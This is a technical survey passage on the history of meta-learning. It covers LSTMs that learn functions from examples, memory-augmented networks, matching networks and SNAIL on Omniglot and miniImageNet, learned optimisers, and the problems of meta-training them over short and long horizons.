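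After 25,000 passes, the LSTM could learn a new quadratic function from about 35 examples. Younger and colleagues give 30 examples in their abstract but 35 in their table, which agrees with the other paper. The test error was 0.00068, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.026 on a scale 0.6 wide.

Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance. Their claim is fair if the comparison is with an ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent, which usually needs many more examples. A method given the form of the function would do better, because six exact examples are generally enough to solve for six coefficients. The LSTM was not given that form and had to learn about quadratics entirely through meta-training.

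### What the memory cells held

Younger and colleagues examined the output of the memory cells after meta-training. In the Boolean network, four cells encoded the sixteen functions in binary. One natural code would have each cell store the answer for one input pair, so the network would fill in the function's truth table as examples arrive. The researchers noted that such a code works only for small sets of functions with few possible answers, and that meta-training had extracted this property from the data.

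The semi-linear network stored three continuous values, as many as its functions had parameters. The quadratic network also stored continuous values, and it produced a signal that shrinks as the step number grows, like the factor 1/t in the running mean. What each network stored thus matched its family of tasks, which is good evidence that the networks had learned what varies from one function to the next. The rule that updates these values remained unknown, and Younger and colleagues considered it very difficult to extract such rules from a recurrent network's weights.

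They had a clearer idea of why the LSTM could meta-learn. Besides the loop of strength 1, they credited the input gates, which learn when to let new information into a memory cell and, perhaps more importantly, when to keep it out. They had included the LSTM in their study because Yashwant Shitoot noticed in 1996 that it strongly resembled their hand-built fixed-weight networks.

### Reception from 2002

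The Ford researchers had arrived at similar behaviour through control engineering. In *Adaptation from fixed weight dynamic networks*, Feldkamp, Puskorius and Moore (1996) called it adaptation and defined it as a system's ability to recognise a change through its inputs and adjust its behaviour appropriately. By 2002, Prokhorov and colleagues were calling the same ability meta-learning in an overview of recent results. Their view that it follows naturally from prior training fits the central claim of the 2001 work, but treats the LSTM as less important.

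Oubbati, Levi and Schanz later used the same wording in robotics. They trained a single recurrent network to control three different wheeled robots without exact knowledge of the robots' dynamics, and described the network's adaptive behaviour as a natural consequence of prior meta-learning.

*Accelerating Neural Self-Improvement* (2023) calls the paper by Hochreiter and colleagues seminal, along with the fixed-weight papers of 1990, 1991 and 1999. Yet Huisman and colleagues found that hardly anyone had tried the plain method on modern few-shot problems, in which a system learns a task from a handful of labelled examples. They suggest this may be because Santoro and colleagues reported in 2016 that an LSTM did worse than their memory-augmented network at classifying handwritten characters. Santoro and colleagues did not report how they tuned the LSTM or how many layers it had.

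### The retest of 2023

Huisman and colleagues instead split each task into examples to learn from and separate queries, and computed the loss only on the queries. The network never received the answers to the queries, so it could safely receive each example together with its correct answer.

They also tested the delayed-target input from 2001 on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, using five examples per wave. The error was 0.04, and it changed little when the network also received its previous prediction (0.03), its previous error (0.05) or both (0.06).

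Their main baseline was MAML, a 2017 method that meta-learns starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent solve a new task. Huisman (2024), in *Understanding deep meta-learning*, reports mean squared errors of 0.04 for the LSTM and 0.18 for MAML with five examples, and 0.010 and 0.033 with ten. With twenty, MAML was slightly better, at 0.005 against 0.007. The LSTM's advantage was thus greatest with the fewest examples. This makes sense if its weights contained knowledge of sine waves that takes the place of examples, although MAML's starting weights can hold such knowledge too.

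On images, the plain LSTM did much worse. Huisman and colleagues identified two likely causes, the first of which was its sensitivity to the order of the examples. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, some training runs never got beyond random guessing, and more examples per class did not help. Their remedy was to run the LSTM on every example separately, always from the same starting state, and average the resulting states:

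s(t+1) = (1/M) Σ m(xᵢ, yᵢ; s(t))

Here M is the number of examples, m is the LSTM's update, and one step covers the whole training set. Since an average doesn't depend on order, every example counts equally by construction. The volume argument was meant to secure the same property, but it was only a reason to prefer an architecture that starts close to it. On Omniglot, averaging clearly raised accuracy and made all the runs converge. On sine waves, the averaged version was at least as good as the sequential one. However, within a single pass, the network can't use one example to interpret another.

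Even with averaging, the LSTM failed on the harder images of miniImageNet, a set of small photographs. Each task had five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The LSTM, with 55.9 million weights, did no better than guessing, even though it received features from the same kind of convolutional network that the other methods used.

Huisman and colleagues traced this to a second problem. In a plain LSTM, the hidden state has to represent both the current image and what the network has learned about the task. The same recurrent layers have to produce the representation and carry out the learning algorithm, though a good representation may be simple and a good learning algorithm complicated. A large enough network could in principle reserve part of its state for each, but gradient descent would have to find that arrangement.

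Their solution, the Outer Product LSTM or OP-LSTM, separates the two. An ordinary network processes the image, and its weight matrices H serve as the hidden state. For each example, a small LSTM computes a list of values h, and the matrix of each layer changes by the average of their outer products with the layer's inputs a:

H(t+1) = H(t) + (γ/M) Σ hᵢaᵢᵀ / ‖hᵢaᵢᵀ‖

The step size is γ, and dividing by the size of each product keeps the numbers stable. Apart from that scaling and the averaging, the update is the same as the 1992 fast-weight update, with h as the value and a as the key. At the output layer, the small LSTM receives the network's prediction and the correct answer. In earlier layers, it receives the unit's activation and a message sent back from the layer above.

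If h is proportional to the negative error, the rule updates H by gradient descent, as in MAML. If h is the correct label, each row of the output matrix becomes a scaled average of one class's features. This is close to a prototypical network, which assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent with one and five examples per class. The plain LSTM here is the averaged version.

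| Method | Omniglot, 1 | Omniglot, 5 | miniImageNet, 1 | miniImageNet, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 72.6 | 84.8 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| OP-LSTM | 84.3 | 91.8 | 51.9 | 67.9 |
| MAML | 84.1 | 93.5 | 48.6 | 63.0 |
| Prototypical network | 83.6 | 93.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 |

The small differences between the last three methods are weak evidence that one is better than another, because each figure comes from three runs, and Huisman and colleagues tuned the OP-LSTM themselves but used published settings for MAML. The gap between the plain LSTM and the OP-LSTM on miniImageNet is far too large for these problems to explain. The OP-LSTM used only about 141,000 weights.

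The second diagnosis is a less certain explanation of the gap. The OP-LSTM separates representation from learning, but it also replaces a list of numbers with a matrix and sends messages backwards much as backpropagation does. If Kirsch and Schmidhuber's argument about storage is right, the matrix alone should bring a gain. The experiment changed all three at once, so we can't tell from it which of them the plain LSTM was missing.

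## 2014 to 2017: recurrent networks with an external memory

The LSTM of 2001 could learn a new quadratic function, which six coefficients describe completely. Many tasks can't be summarised so briefly. To learn the names of fifteen unfamiliar characters, a network has to keep a description of each character with its name, so the amount it must store grows with each new character. A hidden state has a fixed size, and once it is full, the network can add new information only by overwriting old information.

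Enlarging the hidden state takes a lot of computation, because the number of recurrent weights grows with the square of the number of units. For this reason, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, consider LSTMs unsuitable for problems that need a lot of long-term memory.

### A memory that the network searches by similarity

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, separated the storage from the computation. Their network has a controller, which is either an LSTM or a feedforward network, and a memory matrix M. Each row M(i) of the matrix is a slot that holds a list of numbers. To read, the controller outputs a key k, a list of the same length, and the network compares it with every slot:

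K(k, M(i)) = k · M(i) / (‖k‖ ‖M(i)‖)

w(i) = exp(β K(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β K(k, M(j)))

r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

The first line is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The softmax in the second line turns the similarities into weights. The result r is the weighted sum of the slots. The controller also outputs β, which sets how sharply the weights favour the best match. If the key is (1, 0) and two slots hold (1, 0) and (0, 1), a β of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a β of 5 gives 0.993 and 0.007.

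To write, the controller outputs similar weights, along with what to erase from the chosen slots and what to add to them. It can also move its focus to a neighbouring slot, which helps it go through a list in order. Every read and write involves all the slots to some degree, so the output changes smoothly with the controller's parameters and gradient descent can train the whole system.

Adding memory slots to a neural Turing machine adds no weights. For a task of copying random sequences, the version with a feedforward controller had 17,162 weights and 128 slots of 20 numbers each, or 2,560 numbers. The LSTM that Graves and colleagues compared it with had 1.35 million weights but a hidden state of only 1,536 numbers. Both were trained on sequences of up to 20 items. The neural Turing machine could then copy 50 items with very few mistakes, while the LSTM's copies quickly got worse beyond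 20.

Another of their tasks was effectively meta-learning, though they did not call it that. Each sequence consisted of 200 bits and had its own random table of 32 probabilities, which gave the chance of a 1 after each possible string of five bits. To predict the next bit well, the network had to learn the table from the sequence itself. If a string has so far been followed by N₁ ones and N₀ zeros, the Bayes-optimal probability of a 1 is (N₁ + ½)/(N₁ + N₀ + 1). After two ones and a zero, this gives 0.625. The neural Turing machine came close to the optimum and appeared to use its slots as counters. The LSTM did slightly worse, although its hidden state had plenty of room for 64 counts. Graves and colleagues suspected that it was forgetting the start of the sequence.

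These tasks were small and artificial. The survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) still described the neural Turing machine as limited to simple algorithmic datasets and as slow and unstable to train.

### New characters with new labels

Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) applied a variant of this architecture to real images in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. (The conference version is titled *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*.) They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. They trained the network on 1,200 characters and tested it on the other 423.

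In the basic version, an episode contains five characters. Each gets a random label, and the network sees 50 drawings of them in random order. It predicts the label of each drawing as it appears and, as in the 2001 experiments, receives the correct answer one step later. The network therefore has to remember a drawing until its label arrives, store the two together, and retrieve them when the same character appears again.

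The labels change between episodes. For an episode with two characters, a hook and a cross, the table shows the same five drawings under both possible labellings.

| Step | Drawing | Delayed label if hook = 1, cross = 2 | Best output | Delayed label if hook = 2, cross = 1 | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hook | none | 1 or 2 | none | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | hook | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | cross | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
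| 4 | hook | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | cross | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A network that ignores the delayed labels gives the same answers in both episodes, so on average it gets 2.5 of the five right. One that uses them averages 4.5. Gradient descent can't improve the score by linking the hook to a label in the weights, because half the episodes strengthen that link and the other half weaken it. Comparing the drawing with earlier ones and outputting the label of the one that matches works in every episode, so training pushes the weights towards this procedure. A network that has learned it can apply it to characters it has never seen.

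With fixed labels, the 1,200 training characters would make an ordinary classification problem, and the network could solve it without using its memory. The function families of 2001 didn't need reshuffling because the same input already had different answers under different functions. A character has only one identity, so the experimenters had to create the variety themselves. (Researchers later used Omniglot episodes to study in-context learning in transformers.)

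### Where the network writes

In this task the order of the drawings carries no information, so Santoro and colleagues dropped the neural Turing machine's movement between neighbouring slots. They replaced it with a rule that writes either to the least used slot or to the slot that the network has just read. The network keeps a usage score u for each slot:

u(t) = γ u(t−1) + wʳ(t) + wʷ(t)

Here wʳ and wʷ are the read and write weights, and γ, set to 0.99, makes old use count for less. A learned gate g between 0 and 1 then sets the next write weights:

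wʷ(t) = g · wʳ(t−1) + (1 − g) · wˡᵘ(t−1)

The list wˡᵘ has a 1 for each of the least used slots, of which there are as many as the network makes reads per step, and a 0 for all others. With g near 0, the new record goes into a least used slot after its old content has been erased. With g near 1, the network adds the record to the slot it read one step earlier. This suits labels that arrive one step late. When a hook appears, the network reads the slot that holds the earlier hook, and the previous read weights still point to that slot when the label arrives.

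### Accuracy on Omniglot

After 100,000 training episodes, Santoro and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on new characters. Each episode used five characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by how often a character had appeared in the episode.

| Presentation | Memory network | LSTM | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36.4 | 24.4 | 34.5 |
| Second | 82.8 | 49.5 | 57.3 |
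| Fifth | 94.9 | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Tenth | 98.1 | 62.5 | 92.4 |

The first time a character appears, blind guessing is right 20% of the time. The memory network did better because it could rule out labels it had already matched to other characters. Perfect elimination would leave five possible labels for the first new character, four for the next, and so on, for an average accuracy of about 46%. The human participants reported using a similar strategy.

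The comparison with humans was informal. Nine people each completed two scored runs, relying on memory alone. They had one practice run, while the network had seen about five million drawings in training. The LSTM's result is more informative, because its accuracy stopped rising after the fifth presentation.

A harder version replaced the five labels with random strings of five letters, such as "ecdba". There are 3,125 possible strings, so elimination is useless. The following figures are for episodes with fifteen characters.

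| Method | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network, LSTM controller | 62.6 | 88.7 | 95.3 |
| Memory network, feedforward controller | 12.8 | 32.2 | 43.4 |
| Neural Turing machine's own addressing, LSTM controller | 35.4 | 77.7 | 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbour on learned features | 32.7 | 50.6 | 60.0 |
| LSTM | 2.2 | 5.6 | 12.7 |

The nearest-neighbour method stores every drawing perfectly and outputs the label of the most similar one. It did much worse than the best memory network, so storage alone can't explain the network's success. The network had also learned which features of a drawing to compare. The new writing rule helped most at the second presentation, where accuracy was nearly twice as high as with the neural Turing machine's own addressing.

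The hidden state still mattered. Without an LSTM controller, the network lost most of its accuracy, probably because a feedforward controller can store a drawing only in the external memory until its label arrives.

Santoro and colleagues normally cleared the memory between episodes. All the labels change in a new episode, so records from earlier ones are misleading. When they left the old records in place, the network learned much more slowly with five characters per episode, though it reached comparable accuracy with ten.

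Training a neural Turing machine with 64,000 memory slots on a 100-step sequence required 29 gigabytes of computer memory, because the simplest form of backpropagation through time keeps a copy of the whole external memory for every step. Rae and colleagues built a sparse version that read only the few best-matching slots, typically four or eight, and recorded only the changes to the memory. This reduced the requirement to 7.8 megabytes, not counting the external memory itself. They then trained several memory networks on Omniglot episodes with at most about 130 characters. When tested on episodes with about 500, all of them did far better than chance, and the sparse version made the fewest errors.

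### Learning a curve from single points

Santoro and colleagues also tested the network on regression, where it predicts a number instead of a label. For each episode, they drew a new function from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that makes nearby inputs likely to have similar values. At each step, the network received an input x and the function's value at the previous input. Each x came up only once, so the network could not look up the answer in memory and had to blend the values of nearby points.

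The Gaussian process with the correct settings gives Bayes-optimal predictions, so it is the fair standard for comparison. After 20 points, the network's predictions followed the true function and were less certain far from those points. With two- or three-dimensional inputs, the quality of its predictions also followed that of the Gaussian process fairly well.

The memory network could not be expected to match the Gaussian process exactly. Two known points that lie close together carry much of the same information, and the Gaussian process corrects for this by considering all the points at once. The memory network changes its memory one step at a time, so it can only approximate the correction. Still, the same architecture had learned both to look up stored labels and to approximate the Gaussian process's predictions, which is a very different task.

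### Matching networks keep every example

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, removed the writing rule altogether. Their network keeps every labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ) and predicts the label of a new image x̂ directly from them:

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

a(x̂, xᵢ) = exp(c(f(x̂), g(xᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(c(f(x̂), g(xⱼ)))

The functions f and g are neural networks that turn images into lists of numbers, and c is the cosine similarity. This is the read operation of the neural Turing machine, except that it compares images and returns labels. If a new drawing has a similarity of 0.9 to the hook and 0.3 to the cross, the hook's label gets a weight of 0.65 and the cross's label gets 0.35.

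The labels enter this formula only through yᵢ. If the hook and the cross swap labels, the output swaps too, whatever f and g have learned. The architecture therefore guarantees that the network doesn't rely on particular labels, which Santoro and colleagues achieved by reshuffling them. It also treats the examples as a set, so their order has no effect. Its memory grows with the number of examples, but so does the computation needed for each prediction.

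With five Omniglot characters and one labelled drawing of each, matching networks reached 98.1% accuracy, against 82.8% for the memory network. With five drawings of each, the figures were 98.9% and 94.9%. The comparison favours matching networks, partly because they used a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image and is much better at recognising shapes, while Santoro and colleagues fed the memory network raw pixels. Also, the 94.9% comes from the fifth presentation of a character, when the memory network had received only four labels for it.

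In other results from Vinyals and colleagues, a convolutional network trained on ordinary classification and combined with a nearest-neighbour search got only 80.0% with one example. A convolutional network trained to judge whether two drawings show the same character got 96.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a good image network to compare images, and rather little from the formula for combining labels.

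The method's accuracy also depended on the task distribution. On photographs of 118 randomly chosen classes, matching networks reached 93.2% accuracy from one example per class, compared with 87.6% using an ordinary classifier's features. But when all the test classes were dog breeds and training had included no dogs, they reached 58.8%, slightly below the classifier features' 59.8%. Vinyals and colleagues thought this happened because the training episodes had mixed very different classes, whereas the test required fine distinctions.

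They also tried the idea on language. The network was given five sentences, each missing a word, along with the missing words, and had to choose which of those words completed a new sentence. It was correct 32.4% of the time with one example per word and 38.2% with three, compared with 20% for guessing.

Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Remember Rare Events*, saw these systems as part of a shared shift from a fixed-length state to a larger, more versatile memory. They also interpreted attention in recurrent translation networks as a large memory that the network searches by content. Their own memory module, which resembles matching networks in its simplest form, did not have to be cleared during training and could recall examples from many thousands of steps earlier.

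### SNAIL: attention over the whole sequence

Matching networks were built for classification. In *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) wanted a model that had direct access to past examples but was not restricted to classification. They argued that recurrent networks are limited because they must carry all information about the past in the hidden state from one step to the next. They thought memory-augmented networks had the same weakness, since their controllers still worked step by step.

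Their network, SNAIL, has no recurrent update. It alternates two kinds of layer. A temporal convolution combines each step with an earlier one at a fixed distance, and the distance doubles from layer to layer, so five layers are enough for a sequence of 26 steps. An attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every step, each a learned linear function of that step's content, and then reads from the current and earlier steps:

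r(t) = Σⱼ softmax(q(t) · k(j) / √d) v(j), for j ≤ t

Here d is the length of a key. The operation comes from the transformer, which appeared the same year. Unlike matching networks, SNAIL also learns what to retrieve, and a later attention layer can base its search on what an earlier one found. In classification, SNAIL receives each image with its label, except for the final image, which has none.

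The table shows accuracy in per cent with five classes. The miniImageNet figures are for one example per class.

| Method | Omniglot, 1 example | Omniglot, 5 examples | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked LSTM | 78.1 | 90.8 | training failed |
| Matching networks | 98.1 | 98.9 | 43.6 |
| MAML | 98.7 | 99.9 | 48.7 |
| SNAIL, convolutions only | 98.8 | 99.2 | 55.1 |
| SNAIL, attention only | as full SNAIL | as full SNAIL | 49.9 |
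| Full SNAIL | 99.1 | 99.8 | 55.7 |

The best evidence for direct access is the gap between the LSTM and SNAIL on Omniglot, because Mishra and colleagues gave the two a similar number of parameters. With one example, the LSTM was about 21 points behind SNAIL. It still did far better than the LSTM that Santoro and colleagues had tested, so the weak LSTM results of 2016 were partly due to the set-up.

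Convolutions alone closed that gap almost as well as attention, but they did worse when there was more to remember. With twenty Omniglot characters, training failed without attention. On miniImageNet with five examples per class, convolutions alone reached 61.2% and attention alone 63.9%. This fits the design, in which convolutions have only coarse access to steps far in the past.

The miniImageNet results are weaker evidence about memory because SNAIL used a deeper image network than earlier methods. With a shallow one it got 45.1%, below MAML. But the deeper network was not enough by itself, since MAML with SNAIL's network scored 75.2% on training classes but only 30.1% on new ones.

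Mishra and colleagues also tested whether SNAIL had learned a general procedure. They trained it on Omniglot, froze its weights and trained only a new image network for miniImageNet. This system reached 50.6% with one example, not far below the 55.7% of a SNAIL trained entirely on miniImageNet. SNAIL had evidently learned a way of using labelled examples that was not specific to handwriting.

Attention alone failed on tasks that require learning from reward, where SNAIL without convolutions, essentially a transformer, did no better than an agent acting at random. Mishra and colleagues suspected that pure attention can't easily process sequential information, such as what happened immediately after an action. Transformers later succeeded in language, where order matters a lot, which suggests that the problem was the training rather than the architecture.

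## 2016 onwards: recurrent networks that train other networks

The memory networks and SNAIL kept what they had learned about a task in their activity or in an external store. A learned optimiser is a trained network that computes the weight updates for a second network, the optimisee, so what is learned about the task is stored in the optimisee's weights, as in ordinary training. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used an LSTM as the optimiser in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. They pointed out that deep learning had replaced hand-designed features with learned ones, while people still designed the optimisers by hand.

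### An LSTM that proposes the updates

Gradient descent changes the optimisee's parameters θ by subtracting the gradient ∇(t) of its loss f, multiplied by a learning rate. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced this step with the output g(t) of an LSTM:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(t)

[g(t), h(t+1)] = m(∇(t), h(t), φ)

Here m is the LSTM, h its hidden state and φ its weights, which stay fixed within a task. The LSTM can imitate gradient descent by returning a small negative multiple of ∇(t). Because h depends on earlier gradients, the LSTM can also use them in computing its updates.

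The outer loop draws functions f from the task distribution and adjusts φ to lower the expected loss, summed over the whole optimisation path:

L(φ) = E[f(θ(1)) + f(θ(2)) + … + f(θ(T))]

Users mostly care about the final loss, f(θ(T)). But Andrychowicz and colleagues backpropagated through only 20 steps of a 100-step run at a time, so using the final loss alone would have given most of these segments no training signal.

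The LSTM's weights φ affect θ(t), and therefore also the gradient ∇(t) computed there. Backpropagating through this dependence requires second derivatives of f, which take a lot of computation, so the researchers treated ∇(t) as if it did not depend on φ.

Suppose, for example, that f(θ) = ½θ², θ starts at 1, and the optimiser's only parameter is its learning rate, φ = 1.5. The first two steps overshoot the minimum, moving θ to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The derivative of the final loss with respect to φ is 0.25, so gradient descent on φ would correctly lower the rate. The shortcut gives −0.125, which would raise it. For the sum of the two losses, the true derivative is 0.75 and the shortcut gives 0.375, which has the correct sign.

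An LSTM that took in all the gradients at once would need a huge hidden state and an enormous number of weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead used one small LSTM for all the parameters, with a separate hidden state for each. It had two layers of 20 units and about 5,000 weights. Parameters with different gradient histories therefore get different updates from the same rule, and the rule fits an optimisee of any size. But the hidden states take a lot of memory. Each parameter needs 80 numbers, so the small network in their MNIST test, which has about 16,000 parameters, needs about 1.3 million. Adam, the most common hand-designed optimiser, keeps two numbers per parameter, a running average of the gradient and one of its square.

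Gradients can differ in size by many orders of magnitude between layers, and a neural network tends to disregard small variations in its inputs. The paper's appendix therefore splits each gradient into two inputs, roughly its size and its sign:

∇ → (log|∇| / p, sgn ∇) if |∇| ≥ e^(−p)

∇ → (−1, e^p · ∇) otherwise

With p = 10, a gradient of 0.001 becomes (−0.69, 1) and a gradient of −1 becomes (0, −1). The second line handles gradients near zero, where the logarithm would approach minus infinity, so a gradient of one millionth becomes (−1, 0.022). Multiplying all gradients by a suitable constant worked almost as well.

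### Tests on new functions and new networks

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the LSTM with four hand-designed optimisers, including Adam and plain gradient descent, and tuned the learning rate of each. The quadratic functions had the form ‖Wθ − y‖², where W was a random 10 × 10 matrix and y was a random list of numbers. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

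| Optimisee in meta-training | Optimisee in the test | LSTM against the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional quadratics | new quadratics | much better |
| MNIST network, 20 sigmoid units | same, new starting weights | much better |
| MNIST network, 20 sigmoid units | 40 sigmoid units | better |
| MNIST network, 20 sigmoid units | two hidden layers | better |
| MNIST network, 20 sigmoid units | 20 ReLU units | failed |
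| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | same, held-out images | faster |
| Convolutional network, other CIFAR classes | same, new classes | faster |

A ReLU unit returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Replacing the sigmoid with ReLU changed the course of training enough to make the learned rule useless. The LSTM did train the CIFAR-10 network well, which also used ReLU units, after meta-training on it, so the failure shows how closely the optimiser had fitted its task distribution. It could handle a wider or deeper network of the same kind, but not a different activation function.

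A single shared LSTM was not enough for CIFAR-10, so the experiments used one LSTM for the convolutional layers and another for the fully connected layers. This suggests that the two kinds of layer need different update rules.

The comparison favoured the LSTM because it had been trained on the kind of problem used in the test, while the other optimisers were general methods with only their learning rates tuned. Andrychowicz and colleagues intended this specialisation. The runs were also very short. The LSTM kept its lead when the MNIST runs were extended from 100 steps to 200, but training a large network takes many thousands of steps.

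### One network or two

In the 2001 experiments, the LSTM received an example and returned an answer. The same weights computed the current function and revised it, so nobody could take the learned model out of the network and use it alone. A learned optimiser is separate from the network it trains, called the optimisee, so the user can discard the LSTM and keep the optimisee once training ends.

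The separation also makes the LSTM's task easier. Backpropagation already gives the direction in which to move each parameter, so even a crude update rule will produce some learning. The LSTM of 2001 received only inputs and delayed targets, so meta-training had to produce the whole learning algorithm.

Two papers from 2016 blurred this difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues built on the 2001 work and described it as feeding the output of backpropagation from one network into an additional learning network. The RL² paper by Duan and colleagues grouped the 2001 work with methods in which a meta-learner explicitly updates a separate model. Neither description fits the 2001 experiments, which had no second model and did not give the LSTM gradients as input. The closest thing to a second model was the extra hidden layer used for quadratic functions, and the idea that it acted as a model was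 only a guess about how the work was divided within one network.

The two designs are still closely related mathematically. The optimisee's parameters θ and the LSTM's state h together form a larger state, which changes from step to step under a rule with fixed weights φ. Cotter and Conwell used the same correspondence in 1990, except that θ is now an actual set of weights.

### Other ways to train and use an optimiser

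Ke Li and Jitendra Malik proposed a learned optimiser in the same year but trained it by reinforcement learning. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their formulation. The state is the current parameters, possibly with the history of gradients and losses. The action is the next update to the parameters, and the policy, which selects an action in each state, is the optimiser. The cost can be the current loss, so an optimiser that converges slowly accumulates a high cost.

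Reinforcement learning evaluates an action by its later consequences, so it can account for a step's effect on later gradients, which the shortcut of Andrychowicz and colleagues leaves out. Li and Malik's follow-up, *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017), also contrasts their aim of a task-independent optimiser with that of Andrychowicz and colleagues, who specialised theirs to the task. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) credits Li and Malik with optimisers that could generalise across network architectures and data sets.

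Ravi and Larochelle used an LSTM optimiser for few-shot learning in 2017. They noticed that the update equation for an LSTM's memory cell includes gradient descent as a special case. The update is an ordinary descent step when the cell holds the optimisee's parameters, the forget gate is 1, the input gate is the learning rate and the candidate value is the negative gradient. They let the network learn the gates, so it can, for example, use a forget gate below 1 to shrink a parameter and move away from a poor value. They also trained the cell's initial content, which gives the optimisee its starting weights, much as MAML does.

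Chen and colleagues removed gradients from the inner loop. Their recurrent network receives the last point it tried and the function's value there, and returns the next point to try. This is useful when gradients are unavailable, as in the search for good training settings. The outer loop still used gradients, so they meta-trained the network on artificial functions whose gradients they could compute. The network compared well with specialised software for such searches, up to the number of steps used in meta-training. It is an optimiser, but it resembles the 2001 design more than that of Andrychowicz and colleagues because it must store everything it learns about the function in its hidden state.

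### What the trained optimisers had learned

Andrychowicz and colleagues had plotted some of their LSTM's updates and seen signs of momentum, in which each step also depends on a running total of past gradients. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) looked for the mechanisms more systematically in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. They meta-trained a recurrent optimiser, whose only input was the gradient, on each of four kinds of problem: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley, a toy classification problem, and MNIST. On all four, the learned optimiser had a lower average loss over the run than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each tuned over 2,500 settings.

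For any given hidden state, such an optimiser turns one number, the gradient of a parameter, into another, the update. The researchers plotted this curve and watched it change with the hidden state. The slope of the curve acts as the learning rate. They also looked for fixed points, where the hidden state stays put if the gradient doesn't change. Close to such a point, linear equations describe the network well, and they separate into independent parts of the form

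v(t+1) = β v(t) + α ∇(t) + constant

This is the equation for momentum. A β of 0.9 means that a gradient keeps 90% of its influence from one step to the next. Some of the optimisers had exactly the β that works best for ordinary momentum, and they performed as well as tuned momentum.

Besides momentum, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that:

- The update curve flattens for large gradients, which limits the damage from a single extreme value. Engineers call the hand-designed version gradient clipping.
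- For linear regression and MNIST, the hidden state drifts from its starting point to a fixed point even without any input, and the learning rate changes along the way. The drift thus works as a built-in schedule.
- A run of large gradients pushes the hidden state into a region where the curve is shallower, so the learning rate falls. RMSProp has a similar effect but achieves it by dividing by a running average.

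The MNIST optimiser also used different learning rates for different layers, although it had no input that identified the layer. It may have relied on the typical size of the gradients, which differed between layers, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that the evidence for this is only a correlation.

Most of these mechanisms were already in the textbooks, so much of the optimisers' advantage probably came from fitting them closely to one kind of problem. The analysis also got further than that of the 2001 networks, whose update rules remained unknown. It helped that each copy of the optimiser handled only one parameter. Even so, the researchers lacked a complete picture of how the mechanisms work together. A later study, *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), found similarities to Lion, a newer optimiser that uses only the sign of each update. (Researchers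 have since looked for gradient descent inside a transformer's forward pass, where there is no separate optimisee.)

### Why longer runs were hard

Meta-training on short runs can favour learning rates that are too low for long ones. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) attributed this to noisy gradients combined with losses that are steep in some directions and shallow in others. Lowering the learning rate quickly reduces the fluctuations that noise causes in steep directions. It also slows progress in shallow directions, but the harm shows up only much later.

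The example loss has one steep direction and one shallow direction. The steep one has a curvature of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The shallow one has a curvature of 0.01 and no noise, and its parameter is still 10 away from the best value. Training has used a learning rate of 0.5 for long enough that the expected loss in the steep direction has levelled off. The table shows the expected loss above the minimum if the rate stays at 0.5, drops to 0.1 now, or drops to 0.1 for only the last 20 steps.

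| Steps from now | Rate stays at 0.5 | Drops to 0.1 now | Drops for the last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

An outer loop that evaluates results only 20 steps ahead would cut the learning rate at once, which is the worst of the three choices after 200 steps. If it uses the same 20-step horizon throughout a run, it never reaches the best schedule, which keeps the rate high and cuts it near the end.

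Wu and colleagues proved that the bias disappears in such quadratic problems if there is no noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and noise. Neural network training meets neither condition. In their experiments on standard data sets, meta-optimisation with a horizon of 100 steps produced learning rates that were several orders of magnitude too small. They exempted few-shot learning, including Ravi and Larochelle's method, because the short run is the whole task.

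Lengthening the horizon creates another problem, which Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018). To compute how an early update affects the loss many steps later, backpropagation multiplies one factor per step. For a single parameter with learning rate α and curvature H, the factor is 1 − αH. If its absolute value exceeds 1, the outer gradient can grow exponentially with the length of the run, as error signals can in a recurrent network.

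The outer loss also becomes jagged. In one example, the function being optimised has two valleys, and a slight change in momentum can change which one the optimiser ends up in. As runs get longer, the final loss jumps almost discontinuously between neighbouring momentum settings, so the gradient at one setting is a poor guide to the loss at nearby ones.

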